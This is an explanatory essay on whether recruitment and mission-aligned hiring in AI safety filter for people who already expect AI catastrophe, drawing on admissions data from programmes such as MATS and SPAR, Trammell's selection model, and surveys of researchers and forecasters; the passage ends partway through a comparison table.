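# Recruitment and mission-aligned hiring in AI safety as filters on beliefs about AI risk

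## How people enter AI safety work and where they are screened

AI safety is the field of research, policy and support work that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including human extinction. The field is small, with about 1,100 full-time equivalents in 2025, up from 400 in 2022, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). Nobody needs a licence to join, and people usually enter through a loose series of steps. They hear the case for worrying about AI, join a student or reading group, take a short course, win a place on a research fellowship and then apply for jobs. Some people leave at every step, and at most steps somebody also decides who may continue.

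People in and around the field disagree about whether these steps select for people who already think an AI catastrophe is likely, people who are willing to consider the arguments, or people who are good at the work. This matters because outsiders treat the field's average estimate of the danger as expert evidence, and that evidence is weaker if people got in because their estimates were already high. *Survey of AI safety*, a poll of AI safety leaders, appeared on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to help others most. A commenter objected that the group was "heavily selected for belief alignment", and an organiser agreed that this was fair for an event about existential risk.

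### From first contact to a job

People first encounter AI safety through many channels. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* lists career advice, conferences, university groups and shared offices, along with the podcasts, videos and online scenarios that often introduce people to the field. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism, is itself one of the main channels. In 2023 Coefficient Giving, a large funder of the field called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, asked people to name the four things that had most shaped their careers. According to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, 25% named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours and 12% named an effective altruism conference. Coefficient Giving ran the survey partly to judge its own grants, which is a reason for some caution, but the question was open-ended and respondents could name any influence.

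Student groups hold talks and reading groups that anyone can attend. A 2026 forum post, *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, ranks the field's programmes by how ready applicants must be and puts local groups and reading groups at the lowest level, with no screening. Selection starts with the students who run the groups. Open Philanthropy used to fund most of these groups directly, then handed the job to Kairos, a nonprofit that started in 2024 to bring people into the field. Kairos (2026) supports the organisers with money and mentors through a fellowship, Pathfinder, which has grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100. The application takes about an hour and includes a recording of the applicant answering two short questions. Kairos also runs workshops of about 30 people each, with six planned between June and November 2026, and considers them the best way to move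 people who already know the subject into full-time work.

Introductory courses come next. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit with offices in London and San Francisco, runs the ones that other programmes recommend most often. The courses are free and online, and each week participants read for two or three hours and then discuss the material for two hours with a facilitator and about eight peers. Most start with AGI Strategy, a 25-hour course taken over five days or five weeks (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can). BlueDot Impact says it has more than 10,000 alumni. Anyone can read the course materials, but BlueDot Impact screens applicants for the discussion groups and reports in *Is the AGI strategy course right for you* that it rejects more than half of applications. It wants people who are already doing something, such as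 applying for roles, writing or building, and it has turned down applicants with impressive CVs who wrote three-word answers.

After a course, many people look for a research project with a mentor. SPAR, which Kairos runs, is the largest programme of this kind. It asks for 5 to 20 hours a week and requires no research experience. Its latest round in 2026 drew 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and Kairos expects to take well over 500 people, or somewhat more than 8%. Mentors choose the participants, rather than SPAR staff, so a person's chances depend a good deal on how they apply. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects in autumn 2025 found a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to between six and ten. One project received 249 applications and another five.

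The full-time fellowships are smaller. Pivotal brings about 25 fellows at a time to London for nine weeks. GovAI, which studies how governments and companies should govern AI, had a record 74 people on its three-month fellowship in 2025. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a four-month programme whose main technical requirement is strong Python programming. Anthropic also asks that applicants be interested in reducing the potentially catastrophic consequences of advanced AI, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026).

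MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) pairs early-career researchers with mentors, many of them from the leading AI companies and research groups. Its summer 2026 cohort was its largest, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. MATS now runs three cohorts a year. Fellows on the winter 2027 programme will work 40 hours a week for 12 weeks in Berkeley or London and receive $1,600 a week plus housing. Applicants need no previous experience in AI safety, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. About 80% of fellows who apply for a 6-to-12-month extension get one.

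In *My MATS 11.0 application experience* (2026), a mathematics and computer science graduate who won a place for autumn 2026 describes the application process. The applicant first submitted a CV and two essays. They then had about a week to provide references, take two tests of about an hour and a half each, and answer 14 questions from nine mentor teams, which took some 4,500 words. A 25-minute interview followed. The whole process took 35 to 40 hours, and eight of the nine teams rejected them. The applicant had already been rejected by two other fellowships and had no AI safety work on their CV, so a strong candidate can skip the lower steps into the field.

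The last step is a job at an AI company, a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, or one of several dozen nonprofits. Competition is heavy here too, and one organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. Employers often ask for "mission alignment", which means sharing the organisation's purpose and is distinct from AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as intended. A Kairos job advert put "Deeply committed to AI safety" first in its description of the candidate. Many fellows go on to these jobs. By MATS's own figures, about 80% of its alumni now work in AI safety or security, and Kairos has traced around 80 people who took full-time posts in the field's core organisations after one of its programmes.

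### Staying away, dropping out and refusal

A step toward AI safety work can change the mix of people who remain. Some people never attempt it, some start but give up, and gatekeepers reject others.

Self-selection is people deciding for themselves whether to approach, apply or stay, before or without any decision by a gatekeeper. Those who stay away are the hardest to study because admissions records don't include them. Programmes encourage self-selection to some extent. BlueDot Impact tells people whose interest is algorithmic bias, fairness or corporate compliance to look elsewhere, and sends anyone who has not yet thought seriously about the risks of advanced AI to a two-hour beginners' course first. MATS (2026) called it "a feature and not a bug" that some very capable people decide against applying. Low acceptance rates probably keep others away. Rates below 5% are common among the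 fellowships, and at least one programme has publicly expressed concern that such figures deter promising people from applying.

Nobody has properly counted the people who give up on entering AI safety, but some accounts suggest why they do. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* draws on rejection letters from about 20 organisations. Almost all of the letters advised the applicant to try again next time, and close to half recommended BlueDot Impact, which is of little use to someone who has already taken its courses. The post warns, partly from the writer's own rejections, that repeated refusal can push people out of the field altogether. This is testimony, but it fits other accounts. Of 18 experienced professionals interviewed about moving into AI safety, seven had reached a point where continuing no longer felt sustainable. Money and family explain part of this. Conviction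 plausibly explains some of it too, since 40 unpaid hours of essays and tests are easier to justify for someone who believes that the future of humanity is at stake. If so, a long application filters on belief even when reviewers don't care what applicants believe.

MATS has become much more selective. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3% of those who entered the first stage, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of MATS's review of its own admissions, gives a full breakdown for summer 2026.

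| Point reached, summer 2026 | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors' teams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Received an invitation to a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The 2026 figures cover completed applications only, so the apparent rise from 4.3% to 5.7% does not mean that MATS became less selective. The first screen removed fewer than one in ten applicants. A scoring system then removed about 60% of those who remained, and the mentors' teams did not rank about three quarters of the people who reached them. Some of these losses may be withdrawals. MATS records the furthest point each applicant reached, so the table does not distinguish people who gave up partway through from people whose scores were too low.

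MATS's acceptance rate fell because applications grew faster than places, not because the program shrank. Completed applications rose from 878 for the winter 2024–25 cohort to 2,210 for the summer 2026 cohort, according to MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* A lower acceptance rate doesn't prove that the bar has risen. Kairos reports that many of the extra applications to SPAR are weak, although the number of strong ones has also grown, but more slowly.

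A low acceptance rate gives selectors more control over the make-up of a cohort. Suppose 10% of applicants are already sure that catastrophe is coming. If a programme accepts 33% of applicants, that group can fill at most about 30% of the places, even if the programme admits all of them. If it accepts 5.7%, the same group could fill every place. The make-up of a MATS cohort in 2022 therefore depended heavily on who had applied. By 2026, selectors could have produced almost any mix of beliefs, or of programming skill, on purpose or by accident.

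Small preferences also multiply from one step to the next. If believers and sceptics start out in equal numbers, and each of four steps passes believers 1.3 times as readily as sceptics, believers end up outnumbering sceptics by nearly three to one (1.3⁴ ≈ 2.9), though no single step looks badly skewed. The real steps are less regular, since people skip some and take others twice. They may also become less independent, because Kairos is piloting a shared database, Talent Commons, through which programmes and employers can exchange what they know about applicants who consent.

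### Telling a filter on beliefs from a filter on openness

A person's risk estimate is the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People in the field often call it p(doom). Concern means caring about AI risk enough for it to affect one's choices, and it depends on both the risk estimate and the person's values. Two people can both put the risk at 5%, but only one of them changes career because of it. Someone at 1% who cares a lot about future generations may be more concerned than someone at 30% who does not.

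A programme can screen on conclusions, by favouring applicants who hold a certain view of the risk, or on openness, by favouring those who are willing to hear, weigh and be moved by arguments, whatever they conclude. In practice an admissions question can screen for either or both, and gatekeepers often say they are looking for concern, which falls between the two. An organiser of a university group who knows Kairos's programmes, but does not work there, wrote approvingly that Kairos screens hard for people who "actually care about making AI go well". A person with a low risk estimate could pass that screen. But other things being equal, people with higher risk estimates are more concerned, so a programme that selects for concern will tend to admit people with higher estimates, even if it does not intend to.

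One way to examine a filter is to ask whether it would let through someone who knows the arguments about AI risk well and rejects them, and whether it would stop someone who agrees with them without understanding them.

Suppose Ines and Karl apply for the same fellowship. Ines has read the main papers and can explain why an AI system that pursues almost any goal might resist being switched off. She thinks the argument fails because she expects developers to notice and correct such behaviour long before it could do lasting damage, and she can say what evidence would change her mind. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.5%. Karl puts it at 40% because the people he most respects are worried, but he cannot describe how the catastrophe would come about. A programme that selects for conclusions would accept Karl and reject Ines. If it selected for openness instead, and its screening worked, it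 would accept Ines and find nothing in Karl's answers to recommend him. With a coding test, it would accept whichever of them writes better code and learn nothing about their beliefs.

Ines may never apply. MATS exists to reduce the risks from unaligned AI, and someone who thinks those risks are tiny can probably find a better use for 12 weeks. Its admissions staff could then treat every applicant fairly and still end up with a cohort in which no one shares her view. A researcher who looked only at their decisions would find nothing wrong.

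## The view that entry filters favour people who already believe

AI safety can end up without people like Ines even if nobody rejects her. The economist Philip Trammell explained how in a blog post called *But have they engaged with the arguments?* His reasoning is the strongest part of the case that the field mostly takes in people who were already inclined to believe in the danger.

Trammell describes people who come across an unusual claim and decide whether to look into it. His examples include the claims that Sikhism is true and that money and talent do more good in AI safety research than anywhere else. People hear a first round of arguments and judge the strength of each one with some random error. Those who find the arguments too weak lose interest, while the rest raise objections, hear a second round in reply and decide again.

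Suppose an argument deserves four out of ten, and people continue only if they rate it at least five. Anyone who judges it accurately leaves, and everyone who stays has overrated it. If they overrated it because of a lasting trait, such as a taste for abstract reasoning or trust in the speaker, they will probably overrate the next argument too, and from the second round on the speaker will be talking almost entirely to believers. This can happen even if no gatekeeper is biased and no recruiter is dishonest.

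### A case with ten steps

Trammell finds the effect more worrying when the case is a long chain of reasoning and each step looks plausible. Suppose the chain has ten steps, a person has to accept all ten to believe the conclusion, and nine people in ten accept any given step. Of 1,000 people who start, 100 leave at the first step, 90 at the second, 81 at the third, and so on. About 387 remain to hear the tenth step, and 349 of them accept it. So 90% of the people who have heard the whole case believe it, but only 35% would if people were picked at random and had to hear every step (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35).

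The believers would also feel very sure of themselves. The 651 people who left rejected different steps, and nine in ten people accept any given step. A believer could go through the sceptics one by one, find that almost everybody disagrees with each one's objection, and conclude that sceptics just don't understand, even though about two thirds of people would reject some step in the case.

Now compare this with a much better case, in which 99 people in 100 accept each step.

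| | 90% accept each step | 99% accept each step |
|---|---|---|
| Hear the tenth step, out of everyone who started | 39% | 91% |
| Believe, out of everyone who started | 35% | 90% |
| Believe, out of those who heard the tenth step | 90% | 99% |

An outsider who only meets people who know the whole case will find that nearly all of them agree with it, whether it is the weaker case or the better one. Suppose the outsider thinks the two are equally likely, then meets one person who chose to hear all ten steps and believes the case. The probability that it is the better case rises from 50% to only 52%. If that person had instead been picked at random and made to hear all ten steps, it would rise to 72%.

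Because entry filters favour people who already believe AI is dangerous, agreement among insiders is weak evidence that they are right. It isn't evidence that they are wrong either, since the field would attract believers in the same way if its claims were true. Finding out whether AI is dangerous still requires examining the arguments, or learning what people who didn't seek them out think of them.

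The numbers are only an illustration, and AI risk may not fit the model well. People in the field often say that AI could go wrong in many separate ways. If so, someone who rejects one of them can still accept another, and fewer people should drop out than in a ten-step chain. The model also implies that one more objection that persuades one listener in ten should make a tenth of the group leave. Committed believers in an unpopular idea are usually more stubborn than that, which suggests that friendship, status or temperament, as well as luck, keeps them in the group. Some people also hear a case out and then turn it down. Effective altruists, for example, listen to arguments for many causes and can't devote their careers to all of them.

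### Sceptics who leave without writing anything down

Nuño Sempere, who forecasts with a group called Samotsvety, applied this reasoning to AI in January 2023. He put the chance of catastrophe at around 10% and objected to estimates of 70% or 80%. In his view, a small, clever community had spent a long time building the case that advanced AI is dangerous, and no community had put the same effort into the case against.

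Sempere quoted a discussion in which Samotsvety forecasters compared AI safety to Christian apologetics, the defence of Christianity by argument. Far more people work full time on defending Christianity than on refuting it. A fair-minded reader will therefore find that the defenders have an answer to every common objection, whether or not Christianity is true. One example was Aquinas's five proofs of God, which take a newcomer a while to understand and see why they fail.

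Someone who hears about AI risk and puts its probability below one in a million is unlikely to spend years as a dissenter in the field. The forecasters worried most about capable people who "bounce off" in this way, such as neuroscientists who doubt that bigger networks will produce the relevant abilities, policy specialists who expect AI to be safe by default, and machine learning engineers who find progress slow (an objection that has become weaker since 2023). If asked for their reasons on the spot, these people would probably give weak answers, and somebody in AI safety would have a good reply. Their objections might hold up much better if they worked on them for several years.

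The forecasters did not think this showed that the worriers were wrong. Defenders of evolution had also developed many answers to creationists, and they were right. Some AI sceptics have since written up their case too, though on a much smaller scale than a funded research field. The blogger segyges collects essays against the idea that AI doom is inevitable, including one by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, which segyges recommends for showing that having many arguments is not a merit in itself.

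Sempere also suspected that some people came to believe for bad reasons after joining. He had taken part in ESPR, a rationality camp for young people. Until 2019 it was organised by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on clear thinking. Sempere thought that taking people out of their normal lives for long periods made them unusually receptive to strange ideas, true or false. He quoted a co-founder who had left CFAR and recalled a mostly hidden aim of "luring people into being scared about AI risk" and possibly recruiting them. He also noted that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often raise their risk estimates, and took this as a sign of social pressure.

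This evidence is thin. An ESPR instructor told Sempere that the camp had separated from CFAR and had been trying to deal with these problems. Rob Bensinger, who replied to Sempere, had attended two CFAR workshops and found neither dishonest. Sempere also warned that he might be arguing with a worldview from 2016 to 2019 that nobody still held. People who move to the Bay Area also meet the engineers who build the most advanced systems, so they may raise their estimates because they have learned something. But if Sempere is right, fairer admissions would not solve the problem, because recruits could arrive with a healthy mix of views and lose it within a year.

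Trammell's model explains why insiders' agreement deserves less weight, but it does not give outsiders a better estimate of the risk. An 80,000 Hours employee, replying to Sempere, described a rough method of taking the high figures from people who know a lot about AI and discounting them for worries like Sempere's, which gave a figure near 5%. Another reader found it suspicious that so many people give 5% and hardly anyone gives 0.1%, and wondered whether 5% just meant "can't rule it out".

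### Hiring people who share the outlook

In Trammell's account, sceptics leave on their own. Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who had spent several years around effective altruism, worried more about whom the movement's organisations chose. In 2020 she objected to their preference for "value-aligned" people, a term similar to what employers now call mission alignment. She could not find a public definition of "value-aligned". Based on how the central organisations used it, the term could mean supporting effective altruism, sharing a general worldview, focusing on the most important problems or doing whatever has the most value.

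Cremer accepted that people who agree get more done, because they don't have to keep arguing about the basics. But she argued that a movement that hopes to act for all of humanity will make mistakes, and needs members who disagree strongly enough to force a proper check. She said effective altruists welcomed small disagreements, which reassured everyone that criticism was healthy, while a person who questioned something central risked looking like someone who "doesn't get it". An interviewer who assumes that everyone who understands the arguments accepts them will likewise take Ines's disagreement as proof that she hasn't understood. Other members told Cremer that they shared her worries but had kept quiet for fear of losing respect or funding.

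Cremer's best figures concern ethics. In a 2019 survey, 81% of effective altruists favoured consequentialism, the view that an action's results decide whether it is right, compared with 23% of professional philosophers. Cremer saw two explanations. Either consequentialism is correct and effective altruists are better at spotting this than philosophers, or something else, such as selection, a shared reading list or groupthink, led them to agree. She said the data were too sparse to settle how uniform the movement's thinking was, and much of her other evidence was personal experience. The survey result is also weak evidence about risk estimates, because a consequentialist may care more than other people about the same risk.

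*What actually is “value-alignment”?*, a later and blunter critique, borrows some of its proposed reforms from Cremer. It claims that effective altruists who call somebody value-aligned usually mean that the person subscribes to an orthodoxy of philosophical, political and methodological views, not just that the person is dedicated to doing good.

Ordinary hiring habits can narrow a field even when nobody asks applicants about their beliefs. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the independent researcher Alex Altair, who had been vetting applicants for a new team, says it is "just so much easier" to deal with someone he already knows than with a stranger from the internet. AI safety researchers cluster in London and the Bay Area, where many of them live with, date and work beside one another, so a preference for acquaintances favours people already in that circle. Academics'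 past suspicion of the field also gave them a reason to keep away. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, likened it to the way people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Transformer, a news outlet that covers AI, is itself fairly close to the field it is criticising, since it gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving.

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy examined the AI safety field's online forums, career advice, AI forecasting, research and prize competitions. They concluded that community-building and the production of knowledge reinforce each other, and they call the result an epistemic community, a group that shares values and ways of deciding what is true. Their paper opens with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads books like *Superintelligence*,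 decides on a career in reducing AI risk and takes a job building language models. The student spends evenings reading safety papers on the same community's forums and never has to persuade anyone outside that community.

Ahmed and her colleagues described the culture of AI safety but did not measure what people believed before they joined, so their work cannot distinguish people who arrived convinced from those who became convinced later. They also chose not to look closely at neighbouring groups such as AI ethics researchers. Many professions train their own recruits and judge their own research, so without that comparison it is hard to say whether AI safety is unusually closed.

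Some people who run outreach share part of this worry. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that reading group members may skim the readings, or notice that they are confused, and still come away believing the conclusions. Karl could easily have come through such a group. Trammell assumed that people leave when an argument fails to convince them. If some of them stay and adopt the conclusion anyway, the agreement of those who remain is even weaker evidence than his model implies.

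### Fellowships in government

The complaint became political in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The article focused on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical knowledge and, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, helps them find one- or two-year placements in Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity.

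Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that a focus on extinction would distract lawmakers from harms that AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought it was clever of effective altruists to reach students early, because the students' views then "get locked in place for a long time". Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight saw a conflict of interest when fellows work on issues where their funder has policy goals. In Fortune, Lazzaro (2023) described the story as one of covert influence, although Politico had found many of the placements on Horizon's own website.

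Most of these objections concern money and disclosure. On admissions, Horizon's co-founder Remco Zwetsloot replied that Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks and that its fellows disagree about them. Open Philanthropy spokesperson Mike Levine said the funder had taken no active role in screening, training or placing fellows. But Politico also found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that opened the fellowship to people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it also said candidates did not need to hold any particular worldview.

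These statements can all be true, since a fellowship can ask applicants for an interest in catastrophic risks without requiring them to think catastrophe is likely. Selecting for that interest would still favour people with higher risk estimates, as would any screen for concern.

Later reports give some idea of whom Horizon selected. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025) criticised Horizon from the right, partly because fellows had worked on export controls for advanced chips, a policy many effective altruists support. But it also reported that Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and that some fellows had published essays opposing apocalyptic arguments about AI and heavy regulation.

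People who fear AI have complained about Horizon for the opposite reason. *Horizon Institute for Public Service is not x-risk-pilled*, a forum post whose title means that Horizon's people are not convinced of existential risk, warns that some fellows actively work against efforts to reduce it. The post is based on conversations with fellows and people who know them, and some readers reported different experiences. This evidence is hearsay, but together with the published essays it suggests that Horizon, at least, admits some informed sceptics.

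Zwetsloot's broader defence was that government offices lack technical staff. He hoped fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary, but that has not happened yet. In October, Irwin (2026) reported in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that no member of the House of Representatives appeared to directly employ anyone who worked only on AI. As long as Congress does not pay for this expertise itself, the organisations that do pay have a large say in who provides it, even if they don't ask applicants about their beliefs.

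By autumn 2026 the attacks had spread from fellowships to effective altruism as a whole. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the US Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" in September. The following month, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in a Stanford student newspaper, accused the movement of a premeditated campaign to win public support for slowing AI down. Accusations about lobbying are weak evidence of how programmes select applicants. Forlini also cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. "Moderate" could mean almost any probability, and most of these people have probably never studied the arguments. Still, a programme that picked Americans at random would now admit many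 worried people, so finding them among new recruits is not enough to show that the programme selected them for their beliefs.

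## The view that concern follows from understanding the arguments

Defenders of AI safety say, more simply, that the field is full of worried people because the arguments are good. They expect people to become concerned once they learn why an advanced AI system could be hard to control, and they suspect that many unconcerned people haven't learned this yet. If they are right, people in the field agree for much the same reason that doctors agree that smoking causes cancer.

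Surveys of AI researchers offer this view some support. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew AI safety terms and whether they agreed with statements about AI risk. One term was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The better people knew the term, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. Field concluded that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it.

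The correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's answers. About ten respondents were AI safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey, and they disagreed with the statement far more strongly than everyone else. If they also scored about two points higher on the five-point familiarity scale, they alone could account for most of the correlation. They know the term from their work, which they may have chosen because they were already worried. The most concerned respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could say they were the ones who lacked understanding.

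Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger survey in 2023. They emailed about 20,000 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views about the future of AI, and received 2,778 responses. Researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median probability of 9% to AI causing human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. But when asked how good or bad very advanced AI would be in the long run, both groups gave a median of 5% to an extremely bad outcome. Grace and her colleagues also warned that people may think about the subject a lot because it already worries them. An older survey of machine learning researchers, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), found only a weak link between knowing about AI safety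 and wanting it to have a higher priority.

### Other fields that attract believers

People who think epidemics are important are more likely to become epidemiologists, and people who worry about the climate are more likely to study it. Hardly anyone thinks this discredits either field. Defenders of AI safety can fairly ask to be judged by the same standard, since every field would look suspect if interest in a subject were a reason to distrust its experts.

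But outsiders have other reasons to trust epidemiologists. If they overestimate an outbreak, hospital case counts will show the error within weeks, whatever the epidemiologists believed when they chose their career. Climate scientists can likewise compare their forecasts with temperature readings. AI safety researchers can also check some of their claims. For example, they can test whether a particular model deceives its users, and other people can repeat the test. They can't check forecasts of human extinction this way, because there are no past cases to count and nobody would survive to confirm a correct forecast.

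A partial substitute is to check whether people who give high estimates of the long-term danger predict nearer-term events more accurately. Sempere, who doubted the highest estimates, said such evidence could still change his mind. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, including specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions with known answers. The specialists did better on AI. They gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did, while superforecasters gave it 2.3%.

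The specialists did worse on climate technology. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The real figure was 0.01 million. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which would fit with technical fields attracting enthusiasts, but in AI the specialists were closer to the truth. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had no clear relationship with people's estimates of long-term risk. More questions resolve in 2030, including one on global temperature.

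Philosophy of religion is a less favourable comparison for this view. In a 2009 survey that Skeptic Ink discusses, 72.8% of philosophers accepted or leaned towards atheism, but 72.3% of philosophers of religion accepted or leaned towards theism. Either the specialists know better arguments, or religious people are more likely to choose the specialism. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (de Cruz, 2018) notes that several writers consider the subject especially vulnerable to the influence of personal beliefs and upbringing. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* compares citing a survey of researchers who work on long-term AI at OpenAI and DeepMind to citing philosophers of religion on whether God exists.

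AI safety is somewhere between medicine and philosophy of religion. Its experiments on existing models resemble ordinary science, while its estimates of extinction risk depend on arguments that nobody can yet check against outcomes. Knowing what people believed before they joined would help show which field it resembles more. It would look more like medicine if most were unconcerned until they studied the arguments, and more like philosophy of religion if most were already worried.

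### Bensinger's replies to Sempere

Rob Bensinger, who worked on research communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, responded in 2023 to Sempere's complaint about one-sided effort. He said outsiders might have worked harder on the case against AI danger, but at a shallower level, with the arguments people use to win an office debate or fill a newspaper column.

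He also thought that the imbalance mattered less as the debate got older. Even if people spent ten times as much effort looking for reasons to worry as for reasons to relax, this would make less difference to the search for the thousandth argument than for the tenth. Most of the important arguments had probably been found already, so readers could judge them for themselves. Bensinger added that effective altruists and rationalists, an overlapping community that tries to improve human reasoning, look for flaws in their own arguments more than Christian apologists do.

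Some insiders have looked for flaws in the arguments for AI risk. Katja Grace, who led the large survey, told Scientific American for *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Matthew Barnett explained why he is more optimistic than most of its members and said he spends a lot of his time disputing those arguments. Trammell's model predicts that informed sceptics like him would drift away.

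Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave a less reassuring account in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* in 2020. He thought people should have done more in the years after *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 to criticise the classic arguments and work out how they applied to modern machine learning. He also saw too much deference within the community. The technology has kept changing, and new kinds of systems raise questions that the older arguments did not address. Garfinkel did notice that many people with milder views had joined in recent years and had some influence, which suggests that the field was not closed to them.

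Judging the arguments directly is good advice for anyone with the time and background, but Sempere worried about which arguments get written down. He pointed out that MIRI paid Bensinger to communicate its research, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to answer him. Bensinger replied that he had himself published a long list of reasons to worry less. A reader thought this single post carried little weight compared with everything MIRI had written about the danger.

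Bensinger argued that this exposes worried people to criticism whatever they publish. If they publish mostly reasons to worry, critics accuse them of hiding the other side, and if they publish equal numbers of reasons for and against, critics doubt that they are really worried. Sempere answered that the published arguments could be lopsided without anyone being dishonest, as the medieval proofs of God were. He said he would still accept experimental results, mathematical proofs or very compelling arguments from worried people, but would give their weaker arguments much less weight. This seems reasonable, because anyone can check a proof or repeat an experiment, but how persuasive a plausible argument should be depends partly on whether someone has looked hard for counterarguments.

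Bensinger agreed that the community exerted some social pressure to accept AI risk, but he thought the outside world exerted more pressure against it. The idea of AI systems killing everyone had sounded weird to him, like science fiction, and he needed time and friends to discuss it with before he could weigh it properly. Sempere had blamed much the same conditions for making recruits too receptive. Bensinger conceded that someone who had found AI risk easy to consider before joining, and later felt pressured to accept it, was probably right about their own experience.

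His claim about the outside world is harder to defend now. In later polling that Robert Wiblin discussed on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the public was much more anxious about AI than experts were, so a newcomer who worries about AI no longer has to disagree with everyone they know. Someone who expects extinction may still seem odd, though, because most people's top fears were about human abilities and relationships.

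A reader of a post about Trammell's model described being persuaded more slowly. The reader held back at first because the case for AI risk was complicated and a clever person might make it convincing even if it were false. Then, over four years, the reader read critics' replies, including some by the economist Robin Hanson, and became more worried because "they didn't seem to even understand or address the main points". The reader later found critics who did address those points, but still wasn't convinced that AI was safe.

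Checking the critics is sensible, and bad criticism is some evidence for a claim. But in Trammell's model, someone who stayed will think that critics who left early miss the point, even if the claim is false.

### Selection among forecasters and builders

Another defence is that, although AI safety attracts worried people, other groups attract unworried ones. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% to AI causing human extinction by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. One commenter suggested that people who put the risk below 1% rarely become AI safety researchers. Another replied that forecasters who put it above 1% might already have left forecasting to work on AI safety.

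This could happen, but it would explain the whole gap only if many forecasters left. Suppose a quarter of the remaining superforecasters gave estimates between 0.38% and 3%, and another quarter gave higher ones. For departures to lower the median from 3% to 0.38%, about a third of the original group would have had to leave, all of them with estimates above 3%. Nobody seems to have counted how many left.

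People who build AI may also have chosen their work because they like the technology. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, a research group that Grace leads, argues that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to enter the field. It reports that researchers working on artificial general intelligence expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did, but acknowledges that greater expertise could also explain this. Expecting AI soon is also different from expecting it to be safe. Tech Brew (2025) reported a University College London survey of 4,260 AI researchers, in which 54% saw more benefits than risks and 9% saw more risks than benefits.

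Not all builders think AI is safe, though. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects statements by current and former researchers at the leading companies. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows AI development. Hubinger's job is to make AI safer, so these statements partly reflect that AI companies employ safety researchers too.

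Even if both kinds of selection are real, they cancel out only if they are equally strong. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who all know the arguments, 300 are worried. Some of the 1,000 go into AI safety, some build AI, and the rest do something else.

| | Worried | Unworried | Share worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who knows the arguments | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| People who go into AI safety | 60 | 7 | 90% |
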